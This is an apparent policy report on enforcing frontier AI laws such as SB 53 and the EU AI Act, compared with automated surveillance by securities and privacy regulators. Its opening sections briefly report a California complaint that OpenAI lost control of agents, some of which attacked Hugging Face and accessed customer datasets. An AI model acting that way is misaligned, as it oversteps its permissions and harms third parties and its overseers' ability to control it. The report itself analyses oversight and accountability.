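California brings its claims under two older laws. Its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and has traditionally applied to problems like polluted water or a blocked road.

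SB 53 fits these facts badly. It penalizes a developer only for failing to publish or submit a required document, making certain misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking the developer's own framework, so careless testing is not in itself a violation. The act also concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

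Parts of SB 53 might still have applied. A developer's framework must cover risks from using models internally, and the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public. But SB 53 excuses statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. Even if the state won under SB 53, it could obtain only a fine. Under the UCL, a judge can also order a company to change its conduct and return money. SB 53 leaves such remedies under other laws intact.

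The UCL penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
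| Each misled user in California (hypothetical number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Judges have discretion over how to count violations and how large a penalty to set, so the last figure is not a forecast. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had calculated it from the number of marketing communications. If a court counted this way, misleading statements about safety could cost OpenAI far more than the attack. An automated search for every copy of a false statement would then help set the penalty as well as find the violation.

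OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. It also says that since the attack it has tightened internet access, better isolated its testing environments and added monitoring. The court had not ruled on the allegations by early December.

### What private parties can try

Private parties can also sue under the UCL. A court can treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice even if that law gives private parties no right to sue. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in 1998, when it let a private organization sue shops for selling cigarettes to minors. Someone could therefore try to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. The defendant could point to the provision that only the attorney general may recover the civil penalty, and the plaintiff to the provision that the act does not limit rights and remedies under existing law.

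Even if such a claim is possible, few people could bring it. In 2004, after a wave of suits over trivial errors, California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property (Goldberg and Hansen, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Progressive Policy Institute). A ChatGPT subscriber might argue that they paid because of a false safety promise. But private plaintiffs can win only restitution and court orders under the UCL, not damages or penalties, so a contingency firm would have little to gain.

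This route better suits nonprofits that want a court order more than money. In November 2026 four of them, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to halt frontier development. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases much of its case on the companies' own statements. It quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also lists harms that have already happened, such as unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

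The nonprofits must first show that they may sue. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organization meets the Proposition 64 test if it uses its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. A group that already worked on AI safety and diverted staff to respond to a developer's conduct might qualify.

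The bigger obstacle is that a judge would have to stop some of the world's most valuable companies from developing their main product because of harm that mostly hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of suits to prevent an AI disaster. A narrower suit to make one developer run a test it had publicly promised would require much less of the court. Document comparison could supply the evidence for that kind of suit, but it adds little to the case for a general halt, which depends on how dangerous the whole technology is.

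Public nuisance is mostly a tool for governments. In California a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury. Hugging Face might meet that test, but a worried member of the public wouldn't. A government can sue without finding a violation of any AI law. Courts disagree about how far nuisance reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court read nuisance more narrowly in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California is therefore a relatively good place to test the theory against an AI developer.

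Product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, applies only after someone gets hurt. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four such suits against OpenAI in October, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. California has combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Automated detection would mainly help these plaintiffs prove their claims. Under California law, breaking a safety rule can create a presumption of negligence if the breach caused the kind of injury the rule was meant to prevent. A missing safeguard could therefore become important evidence after an accident, even if no one could sue over it before.

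Consumer-protection claims depend on the difference between what a company told its customers and what it did, so software that compares documents is well suited to them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 in coordinated but separate cases, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. None of these states has a frontier law like California's, so an attorney general can sue without an AI statute. The eight states share counsel, which suggests one way for small offices to take on a large defendant.

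Investors have the most money at stake. If a listed developer worth $1 trillion lost 2% of its value when a false safety statement was exposed, its shareholders would lose $20 billion on paper, or 20,000 times the penalty cap in SB 53. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Under federal law, investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, they have to show intent or recklessness, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The share price must also fall, so investors have no claim over a grave violation that doesn't lower it, though they might have one over a minor violation that embarrasses the company.

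### Injury and arbitration

People with a private right of action may still be unable to sue in federal court. The US Constitution limits federal courts to plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court has held that a violation of a statute doesn't always cause one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other companies. The Court let only those 1,853 claim damages for the false labels, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the error in the other 6,332 people's files.

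Automated detection is very good at finding errors that have never affected anyone, and a search of a company's records can reveal thousands of them. In an earlier case that Goldberg and Hansen also cite, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider, and the appeals court then let the plaintiff continue. Goldberg and Hansen mistakenly write that the Court said the case should be dismissed because the plaintiff had no concrete injury. Some errors in a person's data are serious enough to count as injuries, and it isn't always obvious in advance which ones.

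State courts don't have to follow the federal rule. Illinois's highest court held in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without any harm beyond the violation itself. But SB 243 requires an injury in fact, and Proposition 64 requires lost money or property. A firm whose scan turns up many harmless violations will therefore look for a state that lets people sue over the violation alone.

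The other barrier is the arbitration clause, often paired with a class waiver that stops users from combining their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such waivers even where a state court would have found them unfair. OpenAI's consumer terms have included both provisions, with a short period for new users to opt out.

Together, the two barriers can shrink a large case until it is not worth bringing. Suppose 100,000 users could each claim $1,000. If 20% of them had a concrete injury and arbitration clauses bound 90% of those, only 2,000 people could join a class action in federal court. The potential recovery would fall from $100 million to $2 million, below the $8.1 million that the plaintiff firm in the earlier example needed even with AI tools.

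Arbitration clauses don't bind the government, and they generally don't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as an author whose book a developer copied or a company that the developer's agents attacked. California's highest court has also refused to enforce clauses that stop consumers from seeking, in any forum, an order that protects the general public. A paying user might therefore be able to seek an order changing a developer's conduct even after giving up the right to join a class action for money.

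### Complaints and collective actions in Europe

Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the EU AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission about the model's maker. But neither group has a right under the Act to a final decision. Under European privacy law, by contrast, complainants can take a data protection authority to court if it doesn't deal with their complaint, or doesn't update them within three months.

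The EU also lets approved bodies, mostly consumer organizations, sue on behalf of consumers under its Representative Actions Directive, which covers violations of the AI Act. They can seek an order to stop a practice that "may harm" consumers' collective interests, without proving that anyone suffered a loss. For an externally visible violation, such as a missing chatbot notice, this is the most direct route from a scan to a court case. A model maker's failure to assess a catastrophic risk would less clearly count as harm to consumers.

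Compensation is harder to get because the AI Act creates no right to damages, so consumers need another law that entitles them to it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. However, new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under these rules, if an injured person shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes the product was defective. As in California, evidence of a violation becomes much more useful after someone gets hurt.

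European consumer organizations decide whether to sue for different reasons than American contingency firms do, because they have small budgets and usually have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Even if a cheap scanner flags many possible violations, it is therefore unlikely to lead to many lawsuits in Europe, and some good cases will not be pursued for lack of funds.

### The dispute over private rights of action

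Supporters of private suits argue that public enforcers have too few staff and may lack the will to act, while victims know what happened to them. American civil rights law has long relied on such suits. In 1968, the Supreme Court noted that the country would have to rely partly on private litigation to enforce the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination in restaurants and similar places.

Illinois passed a biometric privacy law in 2008 that let individuals sue over the collection of face scans, and Texas passed a similar one in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce. Facebook's photo-tagging feature scanned faces in both states. Illinois users sued in 2015 and won a $650 million settlement. Texas brought no case under its law until 2022, when it sued Facebook's owner, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The private plaintiffs sued seven years before Texas did, over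 a feature that anyone could see. But Texas obtained more than twice as much money, and it may have benefited from the Illinois plaintiffs' work.

Goldberg and Hansen, lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies, argue against private rights of action. They argue that lawyers who keep a share of the proceeds look for technical breaches that affect many people, whether or not anyone was harmed. A public investigator first asks whether the developer, the business using the model or the user caused the problem, and can then choose a fitting response. The investigator can also offer a cure period, during which a company can fix a violation to avoid the penalty. Bonta said in 2021 that 75% of the companies that received notices to cure under California's privacy law had come into compliance. Goldberg and Hansen add that a class settlement over a technical breach can wipe out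 the claims of the few members who suffered real harm.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They contrast an average payout of $506 for plaintiffs in Illinois biometric cases with $11.5 million for the lawyers, but the first figure is for one person and the second is for a whole case. In a class of 50,000 people, payouts of $506 each would total $25.3 million, and the lawyers' share would be a little under a third of the combined total. They also wrote that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but California enacted SB 243, which includes one, later the same year. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

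Cheap detection weakens part of the case for private suits. If an attorney general's office can scan every system card in an afternoon, it no longer needs private lawyers to find externally visible violations, and victims know little that the scan doesn't show. Victims of an AI developer often know little about its internal violations either. But the shortage of staff to bring cases remains and gets worse as the number of findings grows, so private suits become more useful for acting on violations.

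Cheap detection makes the opponents' main worry more serious. Software finds technical breaches, such as a missing notice, most cheaply, and a law with statutory damages and no injury requirement would reward lawyers for pursuing all of them. But a developer can run the same scan first and fix a notice in a day, so it has less excuse for the breach. The complaint that private lawyers sue first and investigate later is somewhat weaker when a dated capture of a web page proves the violation, but it still applies to disputes about what happened inside a company, where private lawyers have to guess.

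The choice of who can enforce is also different for frontier laws, because they cover so few large developers that one well-staffed office could review every flag. Its lack of will is a bigger problem than its lack of time. A private right to sue that is limited to injured people wouldn't cover a skipped safeguard that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and one with large statutory damages would encourage lawsuits over ambiguous wording.

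American environmental law has long used an arrangement between the two. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories must measure what they discharge and report it regularly. In the 1980s environmental groups compared those reports with the factories' permits, much as the Midas Project compares system cards with frameworks, and sued when discharges exceeded the permitted limits. A group must give 60 days' notice before suing, and it cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Penalties go to the Treasury, but the court can order the polluter to pay a successful group's legal costs.

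A similar rule for SB 53 would give the attorney general the first chance to act on a tip but would not let the office ignore it indefinitely. SB 53's duties would need to be clearer than they are now, because a court can compare a discharge figure with a permit far more easily than it can decide whether safeguards are "appropriate". Such suits would probably have to stay in state court. To sue in federal court, an environmental group must show that a member was harmed, for instance because they stopped swimming in a polluted river, and few people could show a comparable injury from a skipped safety test.

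## Automated monitoring by regulators: the record in securities and privacy

Public agencies were using computers to search for violations long before there were laws about frontier AI. American securities regulators have the best data for this, because brokers and listed companies must report to them in a standard form. Privacy regulators mostly have to gather their own evidence from individual websites.

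### How regulators search trading records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, polices securities markets with the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts that for decades they asked brokers about particular trades on paper forms called blue sheets, which an electronic version replaced in the late 1980s. Blue sheets work only if the regulator already knows which trades to ask about, so FINRA's predecessor, under a 1996 settlement with the SEC, built an audit trail, a time-ordered record of every order in Nasdaq shares.

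That record covered only part of the market. A trader could buy shares in one place and options in another, and investigators had to combine records in different formats, which was slow and error-prone. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that tracks orders for shares and options across all American markets. The exchanges and FINRA reported in July 2024 that it was fully running. Its planners had expected 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been significantly higher.

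Software can search these records for relationships that no single broker would notice. For example, an outside account might buy the same share as a large fund, earlier on the same day, in 60 of the fund's 200 big trades in a year. If coincidence would explain about ten matches, the account deserves a closer look. The pattern is not proof, since both traders may follow the same news, so investigators would next look for a connection between the account's owner and someone at the fund.

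The SEC alleged a scheme of this type against Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, a former finance professional. Billimek told Williams about his employer's market-moving trades in advance, and Williams traded in the same securities that day. The scheme made at least $47 million in illegal profits. Better Markets (2026), an investor advocacy group, cites the case as proof of the CAT's value. The case shows that the database helps with real cases, though investigators might also have caught the pair with the older systems, but more slowly.

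### From a missing digit to a penalty

The SEC also searches company accounts, and one of its programmes, which has led to sanctions, concerns earnings per share. This figure is a company's profit divided by its number of shares, and American companies report it to the nearest cent. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $12.4 million has earned 12.4 cents a share, which rounds down to 12. If its accountants find another $100,000 in profit, the figure becomes 12.5 cents and rounds up to 13. That extra cent may be enough to meet analysts' forecasts.

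If nobody adjusted the accounts, the first digit after the decimal point in a company's earnings per share, measured in cents, would be a 4 about a tenth of the time. *Quadrophobia* (2022) found that 4s appear less often than that, and that a company's record of avoiding them predicts later corrections to its accounts, SEC enforcement and class actions. Such a record is only a lead, because an honest company has about a 1.5% chance of reporting no 4s over 40 quarters. A regulator that screened 4,000 honest companies would flag about 59 of them.

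In 2018 the SEC sent inquiries to at least ten companies about adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number*. The report's sources said SEC economists had replicated parts of the study. The agency has never formally announced the effort, which became known as the EPS Initiative. However, Law360's *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* (2021) noted that a press release described it as using "risk-based data analytics" to find accounting and disclosure violations.

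The first two cases from the SEC's EPS Initiative came in September 2020 (Cadwalader 2020). Sidley's *SEC's Issuer Initiatives See First Settled Actions* (2020) reported penalties of $5 million for Interface, a carpet maker, and $1.5 million for Fulton Financial, a bank. Both companies had met or slightly beaten forecasts for several consecutive quarters before their earnings dropped sharply. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First "EPS Initiative" Enforcement Actions* suggested that this pattern might trigger the SEC's software. According to the SEC, Interface's accountants made unsupported manual adjustments in 2015 and 2016, often when internal forecasts pointed to a shortfall. Fulton had set money aside against a fall in the value of some mortgage rights, then released it in a quarter when the extra cent per share brought earnings up to the forecast.

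By early 2023 the initiative had led to penalties against at least six companies:

| Company | Year of settlement | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | 2020 | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial | 2020 | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group | 2021 | $6 million |
| Rollins | 2022 | $8 million |
| Surgalign | 2022 | $2 million |
| Gentex | 2023 | $4 million |

The total is $26.5 million. Choi and Fontana report in *The SEC Is Scrutinizing Earnings Management Practices* that by the time the SEC had charged the first three companies, it had also charged four individuals, and three executives had agreed to be suspended from practising before it as accountants. At Surgalign, four senior executives had to return nearly $600,000 in bonuses, according to one of Compliance Week's *All EPS Initiative articles*.

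Each of these penalties was larger than the $1 million that California can claim for a violation of SB 53. But six companies is few in a market of thousands, and the process was slow. Interface settled about five years after its first improper adjustment. Software can scan every company's earnings in minutes, but the SEC still has to obtain internal records and work out why an accountant changed a number.

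### Whether surveillance reduced misconduct

The most direct study of market surveillance, by Michael Aitken, Douglas Cumming and Feng Zhan, compared stock exchanges in different countries and over time. *Surveillance Rules May Exacerbate Crime* (Flanagan, 2014) reports their finding that more detailed trading rules and surveillance led to significantly fewer cases of insider trading but higher profits per case. More surveillance would normally uncover more cases, so the fall suggests that it deterred insider trading, unless traders became better at hiding it.

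The higher profits can cancel much of the gain from having fewer cases. Suppose that cases fall by 40%, from 100 to 60 a year, while the average illegal profit rises from $50,000 to $80,000. Total illegal profits then fall only from $5 million to $4.8 million. The average may rise because the people who give up are those with small opportunities.

Studies of individual SEC cases also find some deterrence. *Do SEC Detections Deter Insider Trading?* examined 398 episodes that the SEC had publicly detected. When insiders trade on good news before a company announces its earnings, the share price tends to rise early. After a detection, these early rises shrank by 0.7% near the company concerned, relative to firms in remote industries. The comparison helps rule out market-wide changes, but early price rises are an indirect measure of insider trading because lawful guesses about earnings also cause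 them.

Seong Jin Ahn, Jared Jennings and Yanrong Jia found that SEC enforcement mostly moves insider trading to other people in the same industry, a result they summarized in ProMarket. If they are right, a drop in insider trading near the person who was caught overstates the benefit to the market as a whole.

Deterrence also fades. According to *Short memories?*, SEC enforcement immediately reduces leaks by company insiders, and the reduction is larger after a long lull in enforcement. When the SEC toughens its sanctions, insiders change their behaviour for about 24 months. A regulator that brought one famous case and then stopped would lose most of the deterrent effect within a few years.

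These studies measure the effects of surveillance in general or of publicized cases, and do not isolate what the CAT or the EPS Initiative added. On balance, the evidence suggests that people commit fewer violations when they see regulators catching others, but it gives little reason to expect compliance to improve in proportion to the amount of data searched.

### The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail

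In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million. That is less than two cents per thousand records, but the database takes in trillions of records a year. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. By March the 2026 budget was about $147 million, according to SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

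SIFMA, which lobbies for the brokers that pay most of the system's costs, argues that brokers have no say in how the system runs and that the SEC, which benefits most from it, has no reason to keep costs down. SIFMA has an interest in the matter, but its argument is sound, because an agency that doesn't pay for data will tend to ask for too much of it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs.

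On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026) reported in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC expects to save more than $100 million a year. Brokers would still report largely the same data. The change would give the SEC a reason to economize, but it would also let Congress weaken market surveillance by cutting the CAT's funding.

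The other dispute is about privacy. A trade association for smaller brokers called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to government surveillance and foreign hackers. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, argues that the database exceeds the SEC's legal powers and threatens Americans' rights, however useful it is to investigators.

Privacy critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) have won most of the argument. The SEC let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting Social Security numbers in 2020 and most Americans' names, addresses and birth years in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed them to delete the names and addresses already in the system. Investigators can still find a suspicious account in the CAT, but following up takes more work because they rely on other sources to learn who is behind it, including the electronic blue sheets that the CAT might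 have replaced.

### Cookie sweeps and noyb's complaints

European law generally requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it uses cookies, small files that can let advertisers follow people from site to site. Software can check much of this from outside by opening the site in a clean browser, recording which cookies appear before anything is clicked, and looking for a button to refuse them.

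The Austrian privacy group noyb used software to produce complaints about cookie banners in bulk. In May 2021 it sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, after its lawyers checked each site. By noyb's count, 81% of the sites had no option to refuse cookies on the first screen. noyb gave each company instructions for fixing its banner and one month to do so.

Within that month, the companies fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies left at least one unfixed. In August, noyb filed 422 formal complaints with ten data protection authorities. Using software to generate complaints had shifted the delay from noyb to the authorities. They interpreted the rules differently, so they set up a joint task force, which took until January 2023 to publish a common position. That May, noyb said that authorities had yet to decide more than 85% of the roughly 800 complaints it had filed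 since 2018, on cookies and other subjects.

Letters from a regulator seem to work better. In November 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites that they did not give users a fair choice about advertising cookies. By the end of January 2024, 38 of them had changed their banners and four more had promised to. The regulator then said it was developing an AI tool to find unlawful banners, and a year later it extended its review to the top 1,000 sites. By then it had already raised concerns with 134 of the first 200.

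72% of the British companies complied before any fine, while only 18% of those that noyb contacted fixed everything. The two figures are not directly comparable, because noyb checked for a longer list of faults and the British sites were larger. But part of the gap is probably due to the British regulator's power to fine companies, which noyb lacked. Such fines could be large. At the end of 2021, France's regulator had fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them.

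In California, websites must also obey the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells a site not to sell the visitor's data. A tester can load the same page with the signal on and off and compare the data the browser sends. If nothing changes, the site is probably ignoring the signal. The attorney general's office ran a sweep of online retailers in 2021, and the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million the following year. In September 2025 California's privacy agency announced a joint sweep with the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut. That month the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, its largest fine up to then, in a case that began with one customer's complaint.

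### What a flag needs before it is evidence

*What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews about detecting deceptive design with nine people who work in or with European enforcement bodies. Deceptive design means interfaces that mislead or pressure users, for example with a fake countdown timer or a subscription that is hard to cancel. The researchers recruited this small sample partly through personal contacts, but it includes people from data protection and consumer agencies who have used or built detection tools.

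Their main complaint was that researchers' tools detect the wrong thing. A tool may flag a page for "urgency" or "confirm-shaming", but an official has to show that the page violates a specific article of a law. Most of the academic tools that Rossi and Parkin reviewed also don't record when they captured a page, which makes the capture much less useful as evidence.

Suppose that a shop displays a timer saying an offer ends in ten minutes. To turn this into a case, an agency would need to:

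- save a time-stamped recording of the page, with enough detail about the browser and settings for someone else to repeat the test;
- show that the timer is false, for instance by reloading the page or inspecting its code;
- identify the rule it breaks, in this case a ban on falsely claiming that an offer is available for a very limited time;
- get an official record of who owns the site, since owners are often well hidden;
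- have a person confirm the violation, and keep a record of every step so that the shop can contest it in court.

Some claims can only be checked against the company's own records. If an online shop says that only two items remain, a scan of the page can't show how many are in the warehouse, so the agency has to send a written request or inspect the premises.

Opinions on language models were mixed. One official at a consumer agency was surprised that a model had found more possible deceptive patterns than the staff had on the same websites, and thought many of its suggestions were worth pursuing. Others had seen models invent faults, such as reporting that information was missing when it was there. Several worried about whether a court would accept a model's output and whether an outside provider would keep the data confidential. Nobody thought a legal process could rely on software alone.

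Even with perfect tools, the agencies could act on only a tiny share of what they found. One participant said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Jin, Sokol and Wagman's model of overloaded reviewers describes the same limit. The agencies therefore run campaigns against one type of violation at a time, often sending letters first and fining only the businesses that don't comply. Some agencies check again later, because companies occasionally restore what they removed.

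A very high violation rate makes it even harder to choose targets. In 2024, 26 privacy authorities manually reviewed more than 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one deceptive pattern on 97% of them. A tool that flags nearly every site does not help an agency decide where to start.

### Why agencies need random checks

Agencies want to look where they expect to find violations. New York City did this for illegal conversions, in which landlords split homes into small units that are dangerous in a fire. After analysts combined city records to predict which buildings were the worst, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%, according to *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*.

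This figure counts successes per inspection and leaves out violations in buildings that the inspectors never visited. Suppose that an agency can make 200 checks a year and divides websites into two groups. Last year, 20% of the sites in group A broke the law, as did 2% of the 5,000 sites in group B. The agency uses all its checks on group A. Over the next year, the violation rate in group B rises to 15%, which increases the number of unlawful sites there from 100 to 750. The agency's data don't show this increase because it checked no sites in group B.

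If the agency had checked 20 sites in group B at random, it would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one violation, and would have found three on average. If group B's violation rate had stayed at 2%, the agency would have found about four fewer violations than by making those 20 checks in group A, which is a small loss for learning when its estimates are out of date.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* proves a stronger result in a mathematical model where risk switches between high and low without the regulator seeing it, and the regulator learns only from the violations it catches. A regulator that uses past data only to decide where a check is worthwhile today does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data, because it stops checking when risk looks low and then doesn't notice when risk rises. The best policy keeps some checks going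 even where they don't seem worthwhile, because they produce information.

These extra checks also deter violations, because potential violators know that the regulator wants the information and will keep looking. But this advantage disappears if they can see the same data as the regulator, since they can then work out when it is likely to relax. The need to keep that data private conflicts with a demand that Rossi and Parkin heard, that agencies in some countries must be open about how they choose targets, to avoid any suspicion of bias. Random selection satisfies both needs, because an agency can publish its method in full without anyone being able to predict whom it will pick.

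There are only a few large frontier developers, so an AI regulator could choose records at random rather than companies. Each quarter it might pick ten commitments from a developer's framework, including some that nobody suspects the developer of breaking, and ask for evidence that it kept them. A developer that didn't know which ten to expect would have to keep all its records in order.

### What AI regulators have to work with

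The SEC's screening worked because every company calculates earnings per share under the same accounting rules. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for developers' disclosures. It only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

| | Securities | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can search | Order records and company accounts | Frameworks, system cards, incident reports and risk summaries |
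| Format | Fixed fields and common accounting rules | Mostly prose, in each developer's own terms |
| Timing | Daily for orders, quarterly for accounts | With each new model, and usually every three months for risks from internal use |
| Who reports | Thousands of companies and brokers | A few large developers |

Language models narrow this gap because they can read prose that older software could not, but they can't make two developers' figures comparable if the developers measured different things. The small number of companies also rules out the statistical approach behind the EPS Initiative. Four thousand companies produce 16,000 quarterly earnings figures a year, while five developers with eight new models each would produce 40 system cards. A regulator could read all 40 closely, but it would be much less certain of what a normal system card looks like than the SEC can be about normal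 earnings figures.

A few standard figures would help regulators monitor AI developers. For example, developers could be required to report losses of control over their agents, like those in California's complaint against OpenAI, every quarter and under a common definition. A regulator could then compare companies and spot a sudden rise. Developers would argue about what counts as a loss of control, as companies once argued about what counts as earnings, so the definition would need regular revision.

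The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) illustrates why regulators should not ask for everything. A central database of AI developers' internal logs would be expensive, and it would hold security details that hostile governments would want to steal. The older blue-sheet method, in which companies keep records in a standard form and hand over specific parts on request, suits AI better. Its weakness is that regulators tend to ask only when they already suspect something, which random requests would correct.

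The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and information from makers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, the Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models.

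In 2025 the Commission said that the office had more than 125 staff, whose work also includes supporting research and promoting the use of AI. It offered contracts worth about €9 million that year for outside help testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by that August, so the office had several employees for each of them. It is harder to find people who understand the models as well as the developers' engineers do.

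California has weaker tools. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they agree on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These confidential summaries could be the office's best source on internal violations, but the developers write them, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the underlying records. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that wants stricter federal rules, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to depend on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

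The attorney general can issue subpoenas, as in the OpenAI investigation, but has to justify and fight for each one. This process suits major cases much better than routine checks. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* concluded that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

The state also competes with the companies it oversees for the few people who can do this work. Of the experts who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Securities regulators face a similar shortage and hope software will ease it. The SEC set up an internal AI task force in August 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) argues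 that AI could help the agency cover a market far too large for its staff. An AI regulator could use the same tools to read every document it receives, but it would still need engineers who can tell when a developer's explanation of a failed test makes no sense.

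## Whistleblowers and outsiders who report what data analysis shows

Some of the people best able to judge a developer's explanations work for the developer. An insider can reveal facts that no one else could find, such as a manager's order to switch off a monitor. An outside analyst finds violations in material that others could also obtain. Insiders risk their careers by reporting a violation, while outsiders mostly risk wasting their time. American law sometimes rewards both for tips to the SEC or lawsuits under the False Claims Act.

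### When the SEC pays for analysis

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million, according to its whistleblower programme report for the 2025 fiscal year. On a $5 million penalty like Interface's, the award would be $500,000 to $1.5 million.

The information can come from "independent knowledge", meaning facts the person did not get from public sources, or from "independent analysis". The regulation, eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, allows an analysis to use public information but requires it to reveal something "not generally known or available to the public".

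The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) explains when an analysis of public material can meet that test. The analyst must combine several sources, including some that an ordinary person could not find and obtain without specialized knowledge, unusual effort or substantial cost. Together, they must support a strong inference of a violation that the SEC could not reasonably have drawn from any one of them. Other analyses can qualify if they "bridge the gap" between the public facts and a possible violation. Merely pointing out that an advertisement guarantees impossibly high returns does not earn an award. The SEC's model of a qualifying analysis is the work of Harry Markopolos, an analyst who spent years trying to convince the agency that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud.

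Several commenters on the rules wanted the SEC to pay for any tip that alerted its staff to something they had missed, as they had missed Madoff's fraud. The SEC replied that the statute already requires the information to be new to the agency, so "analysis" must require more than that. AI makes this disagreement more important because a model may find in an afternoon records that would have taken an analyst weeks to find in 2020. As more sources become easy to find, fewer analyses will meet the SEC's test, even if nobody at the agency has run the same search.

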